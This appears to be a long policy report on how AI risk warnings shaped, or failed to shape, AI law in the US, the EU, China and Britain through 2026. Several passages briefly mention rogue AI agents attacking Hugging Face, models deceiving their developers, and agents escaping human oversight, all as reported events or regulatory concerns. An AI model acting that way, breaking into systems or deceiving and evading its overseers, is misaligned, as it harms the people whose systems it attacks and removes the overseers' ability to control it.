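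Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons has held up better. In May 2025, near the start of the period he had named, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This was the company's judgement about its own product, and nobody has shown that AI has made an attack possible.

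Sceptics have been wrong too. In January 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that even a far larger language model would not learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. A model released that year could correctly answer a question about this. Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Neither side has always been right, so legislators should ask witnesses for specific predictions that can be checked before the next hearing.

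### What the sceptics argue

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest award, with Hinton and Bengio, but disagrees with them about the danger. He argues that language models lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan reliably, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and expects engineers to give future systems safe goals. He compares regulating superintelligence now to regulating transatlantic jet travel in 1925. He would regulate uses of AI but not research, because he thinks limits on research would entrench a few large companies.

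Progress in 2026 has weakened LeCun's first argument, since AI now does well on many tests he might have expected it to fail. That progress does not settle his second, although the attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents can cause harm without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun has commercial interests too. He worked for years at Meta, which had reason to oppose rules on openly released models, and then founded a company to develop an alternative to language models.

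Marcus agrees that language models are unreliable and that companies exaggerate how close they are to AGI. He still asked the Senate to create a new agency, and he supports international oversight, because unreliable systems can do great harm when millions of people use them. So someone who doubts that AGI is near can still want strong regulation, though probably not a halt designed to prevent superintelligence.

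The disagreement helped defeat a California bill in 2024. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, while LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and two other academics to lead a working group on frontier AI. The group's 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers. That September, Newsom signed a milder law that drew on the report, one of the clearest cases of experts shaping an AI law.

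In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that the reports of 18 state expert committees on AI consistently emphasised benefits over risks. They also cite a finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, though this may be because states that already wanted to regulate were more likely to appoint a committee.

### Does agreement among experts change minds?

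Most experiments on this question concern climate change. In 2014 Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported that telling Americans about even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced their support for environmental policy. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues reported a test of the opposite message, that nearly all climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement became about half a standard deviation more accurate, but their worry rose by only a twentieth of a standard deviation and their support for public action did not change. Expert disagreement may therefore reduce support for a policy more than expert agreement increases it.

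AI experts could not honestly send such a strong message about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, but 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts could truthfully tell Congress that most of them take the danger seriously, though this small survey may not represent the whole field.

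A typical expert might reassure the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public about 71 possible developments in AI. On a scale with zero as its midpoint, the experts' average risk rating was 19% and the public's was 35%. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters also considered large-scale harms from AI more likely and more serious than experts did. Legislators who picked AI researchers at random to testify would probably hear less alarm from them than from their constituents.

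Officials' views have changed over the same period as the warnings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that a majority of Republican officials had come to support government regulation of AI. It is hard to say why, because ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the first Senate hearings all came between the two surveys or close to them. Many officials said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI, which suggests they would welcome advice.

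Voters who disbelieve Sam Altman may still want Congress to restrain OpenAI, so low trust in AI companies does not necessarily help the opponents of regulation. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Americans were more likely to support restrictions if they trusted AI companies less, trusted the government more, or saw more risk.

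## What has alarm about AI produced in American law?

President Biden issued the first federal rules to bind frontier AI developers in an executive order on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some states have since passed laws that are harder to undo, but the ones aimed at frontier models mostly require companies to disclose their safety practices.

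### Biden's order

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Owners of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP at the time, so the order mostly prepared for larger ones.

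Since Congress never put the reporting rules into a statute, Trump needed no vote to cancel them.

Congress has passed laws on narrower harms from AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Only two members of the House voted against it. The victims were easy to identify and hardly anyone wanted to defend the images, so the vote is weak evidence of how Congress would treat a limit on AGI.

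### What the states require

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out large models regardless of how they were used, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much milder bill, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

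| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Safety plan | Required | Large developers must publish one | Large developers must publish one |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
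| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 defines a large developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the highest fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a company for breaking its own published plan, which makes it easier to hold the company to its promises, but the company writes the plan.

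SB 53 also leaves unclear whether a company would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which nobody was hurt. A loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, but a separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

Other state laws that took effect in January 2026 deal with more familiar harms. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. California requires companies that run companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. These laws could prevent harm, but a company could obey all of them and still build AGI.

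### The fight over state laws

Technology companies have asked Congress to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws with a federal law. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

This was a heavy defeat for the companies, but it was not a vote for regulating frontier AI. Many Republicans were defending states' right to govern themselves, and others wanted to keep state laws that protect children or musicians. Senators could agree that states should be free to regulate AI without agreeing on what the regulations should say.

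Trump then tried to reach a similar result without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

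### An order prompted by a breakthrough

The main federal action on frontier models in 2026, Executive Order 14409, came before the summer's accidents. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes it as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. If so, this is a rare case of a government that opposed regulation acting on safety because of what a model showed it could do.

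*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

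Taking part in the government's review is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. According to reports cited by Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI".

Industry pressure helped to weaken the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was about to sign a similar version in late May but cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something only "doomers" wanted. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a model. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because laboratories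 could take part without delaying their releases.

The order still gives officials experience of testing frontier models, which they would need under any stricter system. Its weakness is that companies can decline to take part. Officials might also use their say over trusted partners to punish firms they dislike, as Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a research group that favours small government, has warned.

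### The bills after the attack

Several of the bills that politicians promoted after the attack on Hugging Face predated it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced theirs a year earlier. In September they asked for a vote, writing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, in which a problem makes an existing proposal urgent.

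| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme | They could not release a model without taking part |
| Obernolte–Trahan FRONTIER Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents and accept independent audits | The commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
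| Lieu–Moran bill | Keep a working "kill switch" | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Kennedy bill | Keep a kill switch | None for the government |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Stop advanced development, then seek approval under new rules | A new department would decide, and superintelligence would be illegal |
| White House accord | Accept internal and outside auditors | None, because it is voluntary |

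The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine a company at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules. The largest companies could afford that, at least for a while, but it would be serious for a small one.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The emergency power it gives the commerce secretary would cover development and internal use as well as release. That makes the power stronger than anything in the state laws, since a model can be dangerous before any customer has used it. But the secretary would have to find that the danger was imminent, and there is no agreed way to tell when an unreleased model is close to causing a catastrophe.

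In exchange for those federal powers, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. It has lost the support of some Democrats and safety campaigners as a result.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 23 September as S. 5493 and Representative Greg Casar introduced the next day as H.R. 10538. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. It would ban training, modifying or fine-tuning such systems, and deploying any not already released, until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules.

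DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below that threshold, but GPT-5, which took more than six times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate, would have exceeded it. The bill would therefore halt the main work of every leading American developer. After the pause, a company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

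The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from working in the AI industry for ten years.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Crowell & Moring list the ability to enter secured computer systems without authorisation among the bill's criteria. The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably had that ability. A broad reading of the ban might therefore cover models that exist today, and companies would certainly challenge it in court.

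The pause has no fixed end. A president who disliked the new department could shorten the pause by approving weak rules, or lengthen it by leaving posts empty. Writing the minimum rules into the bill would be safer.

Unlike most other proposals, this one tries to connect American law to a global regime. The new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Their objection is reasonable if the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. But a law that paused American development in return for a matching Chinese pause might answer it, and would give American negotiators something to offer.

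### Why nothing passed before the election

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September, which took the place of a law. AP reports that the accord does not rule out future regulation but largely concerns voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. No company can be fined for breaking it. A later law could make the audits compulsory, but companies could also cite the accord to argue that they don't need a law.

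Congress had nearly four months between the attack on Hugging Face and the election, longer than the 87 days it needed to pass the drug law after the thalidomide story. But the most public warnings came only in September, just before the House left for a six-week recess. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the recess, and Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax, so Republican leaders had little reason to make time for a bill, even one with Republican sponsors.

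The Senate was no closer, because most bills there need 60 votes and no AI bill had close to that support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released the text by mid-September. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, although the warnings were then at their height.

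Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to avoid these obstacles by asking for unanimous consent for his kill-switch bill, a request that a single objection could block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only action Congress could plausibly take in time was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

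So the obstacles were partly bad timing and partly disagreement. A longer session would have given Thune and Klobuchar a chance to finish their draft, but it might not have changed Trump's mind or settled the dispute over state laws.

### The midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats for Democrats, with two House seats in Louisiana to be decided on 12 December.

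AI seems to have mattered in the campaign. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. But the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The poll also combined AI and data centres, so we can't tell how many of these voters were thinking about AI itself.

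Voters also decided local ballot measures on data centres. The best figure for election day is 41 measures in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. It comes from The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which appeared after officials had counted the votes on all 41, and it matches Ballotpedia's tally. Published counts range from "nearly 40" to at least 45, mainly because some appeared before all the results were in and trackers disagreed about which measures to include. For the year up to 13 November, McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) lists 47 measures, 46 of which limited data centres. Four more were due in December.

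The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a large data centre was already under construction. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that about three-quarters of voters there rejected a proposal to slow such projects, after the mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against it.

Few of the measures were complete bans. Many applied for a limited period, such as 180 days, or only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. A building just under that limit could hold about 25,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would reach the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill in

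10²⁵ / (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

A town that keeps out the largest data centres could therefore still host frontier training, and the developer can build in another town anyway. State action could have more effect. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A long moratorium there might slow the growth of American compute.

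### Were voters afraid of AGI?

Most of the evidence suggests that people opposed data centres because of their local effects. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building data centres in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Even that 13% must include people who worry about things other than AGI, such as privacy or the power of large companies.

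The backlash also began before the alarm of 2026. In November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices, after six increases in household bills in two years. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) already predicted that the issue would affect the midterms.

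Some evidence, however, links opposition to data centres with fear of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Fear of AI and anger about bills may reinforce each other. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, thinks data centres also stand for people's fear of losing their jobs. He may be right, but neither poll separates fear about jobs from fear of losing control of AI.

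It is also hard to say how many votes the issue changed. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. But some people may have adopted their preferred candidate's position on data centres, rather than choosing the candidate because of it. The economy and the war with Iran would probably have hurt Republicans anyway.

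The two kinds of concern lead to different laws. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from electricity costs that data centres cause. No bill on the safety of frontier models had reached that stage. Politicians who feel pressure over AI can relieve much of it by lowering electricity costs, without affecting the development of AGI.

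### What could pass in 2027?

Democrats will control which bills reach a vote, but they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. If Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 30 House Republicans (about a sixth of them) and 11 Republican senators (about a quarter).

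Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress but later said he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Congress could attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that he would not want to block. Otherwise, a strict law on frontier models will probably pass only if Trump changes his mind or an event is serious enough to turn many Republicans against him on this issue.

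Democrats also have other priorities. Their plans for the first 100 days centre on living costs and oversight of the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Democrats who support AI regulation want different measures. Yassamin Ansari wants the Sanders–Casar pause and ban to come first, while Ro Khanna plans a bill that would forbid models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was elected to the House and wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them.

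The argument over state laws may be the hardest to settle. AP reported that, as of early December, members of Congress had not agreed on whether a federal law should override them. An override would give companies a single set of rules, and some of them might accept audits in return. Supporters of state laws fear that Congress would remove existing protections and then fail to enforce the new ones. A federal minimum that let states go further would ease that fear but offer companies much less. A temporary override that ended unless the federal system was working might be a better compromise.

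Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. That would make Trump more likely to sign a bill, but the bill would leave out most of what people who fear AGI want.

A law aimed at China may come sooner. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks Congress might restrict exports of AI chips before the new members take their seats, and hearings in early December about the risk of Nvidia's chips reaching China added to the pressure. Such a law would be binding and would respond to one kind of alarm about AI, but it would not make a joint regime with China easier to negotiate.

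### Money and campaigners

The industry can spend far more than its opponents. Musk alone gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). He has many political interests, so we can't say how much of that was about AI. Capital B also repeats a claim by Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 on the ballot measures. The group is involved in the fight, so the ratio may be too high, but few people would dispute that the industry had more money.

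It still lost 40 of the 41 votes. Advertising apparently did little to persuade people who could see the building or the bill for themselves. In the case of Executive Order 14409, by contrast, a few well-connected men stopped a signing ceremony overnight. Industry seems to have the most influence when a few officials decide a technical question that few voters follow, as is usually the case with rules for frontier models.

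AI companies are also divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports safeguards. In Ohio, AI companies put millions of dollars into races on both sides, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Safety rules could gain some wealthy supporters from this split, who would also try to shape the rules to suit themselves.

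In early December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Congress would then have to pass the hardest measure first, the reverse of the usual order, but demanding a halt may also make audits and emergency powers look moderate. Steinhauser's group praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but said it wanted "a more measured approach".

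### Measured against the conditions for a law

The alarm of 2026 met few of the conditions under which a shock tends to produce a law. Most people could not see the harm done to Hugging Face. The president and the Speaker argued that a halt would give China the lead. Supporters had several texts but had not agreed on one, and no federal agency could refuse permission for a training run while Congress argued.

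Two conditions looked better. Hawley and Blumenthal blamed the way companies test and develop AI rather than a criminal or a foreign country. And opposition had not become entirely partisan, since Republicans helped write most of the leading bills. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. She has an interest in saying so, but the list of Republican co-sponsors supports her view.

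California's SB 53, by contrast, followed a failed bill, a year of work by experts and a deal that removed the most disputed provisions. No disaster sped up its passage. It therefore fits accounts in which attention builds up over time better than those in which a single event makes legislation possible. The same process made the law weak, because its author gave up provisions including the ban on dangerous releases and the audits.

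None of these measures, state or federal, allows an official to stop a company from training AGI. The FRONTIER Act would come closest among the bills with Republican support. If an AI accident killed people in 2027, Congress could start from that bill's text, but it would first have to decide what to do about the states.

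## How have the European Union, China and Britain responded?

Congress may have failed to regulate frontier AI more because of how American institutions work than because the public wasn't alarmed enough. Other governments face fewer obstacles. A British government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants, and a Chinese regulator can issue binding rules without asking the legislature. The European Union needs the agreement of its Parliament and most of its national governments, but it was already considering an AI bill when ChatGPT appeared.

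### The European Union had a bill ready

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks.

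EU governments had begun discussing rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. Their joint position, adopted six days after the release, left most of the details to the Commission. By June 2023 the Parliament wanted developers to assess and reduce their models' risks before selling them. ChatGPT probably made the rules more demanding.

That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany hoped their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha could compete with American companies. Negotiators compromised in December on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for the largest.

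Since August 2025, developers who offer a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to document how it works, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

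A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. It names four risks, including loss of control, that developers of the largest models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. It is too early to judge how the Commission will use these powers, but as written they are far stronger than anything in American law.

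The EU AI Act's rules cover only the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches that market, as well as AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems through the Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin. They were moved to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards were not ready, and businesses had lobbied for one. The Omnibus also banned AI systems for making sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, from December 2026.

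The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which were part of the Commission's original proposal, but not the duties for frontier models, which were expanded after ChatGPT. One likely reason is that the frontier duties fall on a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk duties would affect thousands of European businesses.

Although the EU already had a bill ready when ChatGPT was released, the first duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months later, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after making changes. As after Three Mile Island, the regulator already had the power to act and did not have to wait for legislators.

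### China regulated public services quickly

China's internet regulator and two ministries issued rules on AI-generated images, audio and text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it did not offer in China. The regulator published draft measures for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, about eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

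China's measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered.

A technical standard from 2024 gives an idea of what the assessment involves. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The standard lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers, but does not list loss of control.

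The regulator also softened the measures before they took effect. The draft would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final version asks them to take effective steps to improve it. The final version exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. These measures therefore allow a laboratory to train a model of any size, as long as it does not offer the model to the public there.

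In July 2026 China began to regulate human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. A draft of the rules, published in December 2025, would have required companies to remind users every two hours that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. California's law on companion chatbots addresses a similar danger, but neither law has much to do with AGI.

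No published Chinese rule caps training compute or requires a permit for a large training run. The closest rules cover research ethics. In force since December 2023, they require outside experts to review some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health. Such a review could in principle catch a dangerous project before release, but the rules set no measurable limit. The regulator's safety frameworks discuss loss of control but are not binding.

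China's leaders could probably stop a domestic company faster than any Western government, with or without a published rule. But a private instruction would do little to reassure Washington, because foreign inspectors would have no published rule to check the company's conduct against.

China's speed is also weak evidence that public fear leads to regulation. The 2023 measures mainly addressed the government's own worry about what chatbots might produce, and surveys suggest that the Chinese public is fairly positive about AI. The measures do show that a government can check hundreds of AI services without halting the industry, and officials could add tests for dangerous abilities to the same process.

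### Britain has inspectors but no law

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023 and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The Conservative government at the time left regulation to existing agencies. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In early December 2026 there was still no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

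The institute has more than a hundred technical experts and a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But it depends on others for access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. The institute was testing again by October, but the interruption is a good argument for giving it legal powers.

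Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defends building expertise as well as passing laws. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with just four inspectors. His point about enforcement is fair, but those inspectors had a legal right to enter factories, while the AI Security Institute has plenty of inspectors but no right of entry.

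In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had used a procedure that rarely produces a law without government support. The government also had trouble agreeing on how far its own rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

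On 12 October the British government said it would explore stronger protections against AI agents that escape human oversight and look at how companies could report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

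A week later, the government proposed an AI amendment to its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, which it had introduced in November 2025 to protect essential services such as power and hospitals. As in Europe, the government could amend a bill that was already in progress. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment should help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, and that later regulations will provide the details. Miller reports in *Cyber security* that many people attribute the amendment to the attack on Hugging Face.

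Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, because the developer of a model used by a power company could count as a critical supplier. Miller reads it more narrowly, as a power to gather information after an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's reading fits the government's stated purpose better, but the later regulations could settle the question either way. Under both readings, the clause would not limit AI training. The bill had not become law by the start of December.

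### An attack at home

A parliamentary committee had called for a comprehensive AI law. On 20 November the British government responded by stressing the role of existing regulators. Days later, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The next day Burnham told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point".

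AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July, according to a Financial Times comment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He has since created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The attack and the letter probably both influenced him, but they came too close together to separate their effects. The evidence that AI enabled the attack is incomplete. Burnham inferred AI's role from the attack's speed and nature, and investigators had not identified the attacker.

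Burnham's main response was diplomatic. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims, none of which sets a limit on AI development: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers' safety work, and AI should serve the public good.

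Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI law, though he accepted that some safeguards might be needed before the summit. The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and Trump has rejected international guardrails. If Britain waits for an agreement, Trump could in effect delay a British law. Britain does not need foreign consent to require developers who sell there to report incidents or give testers access.

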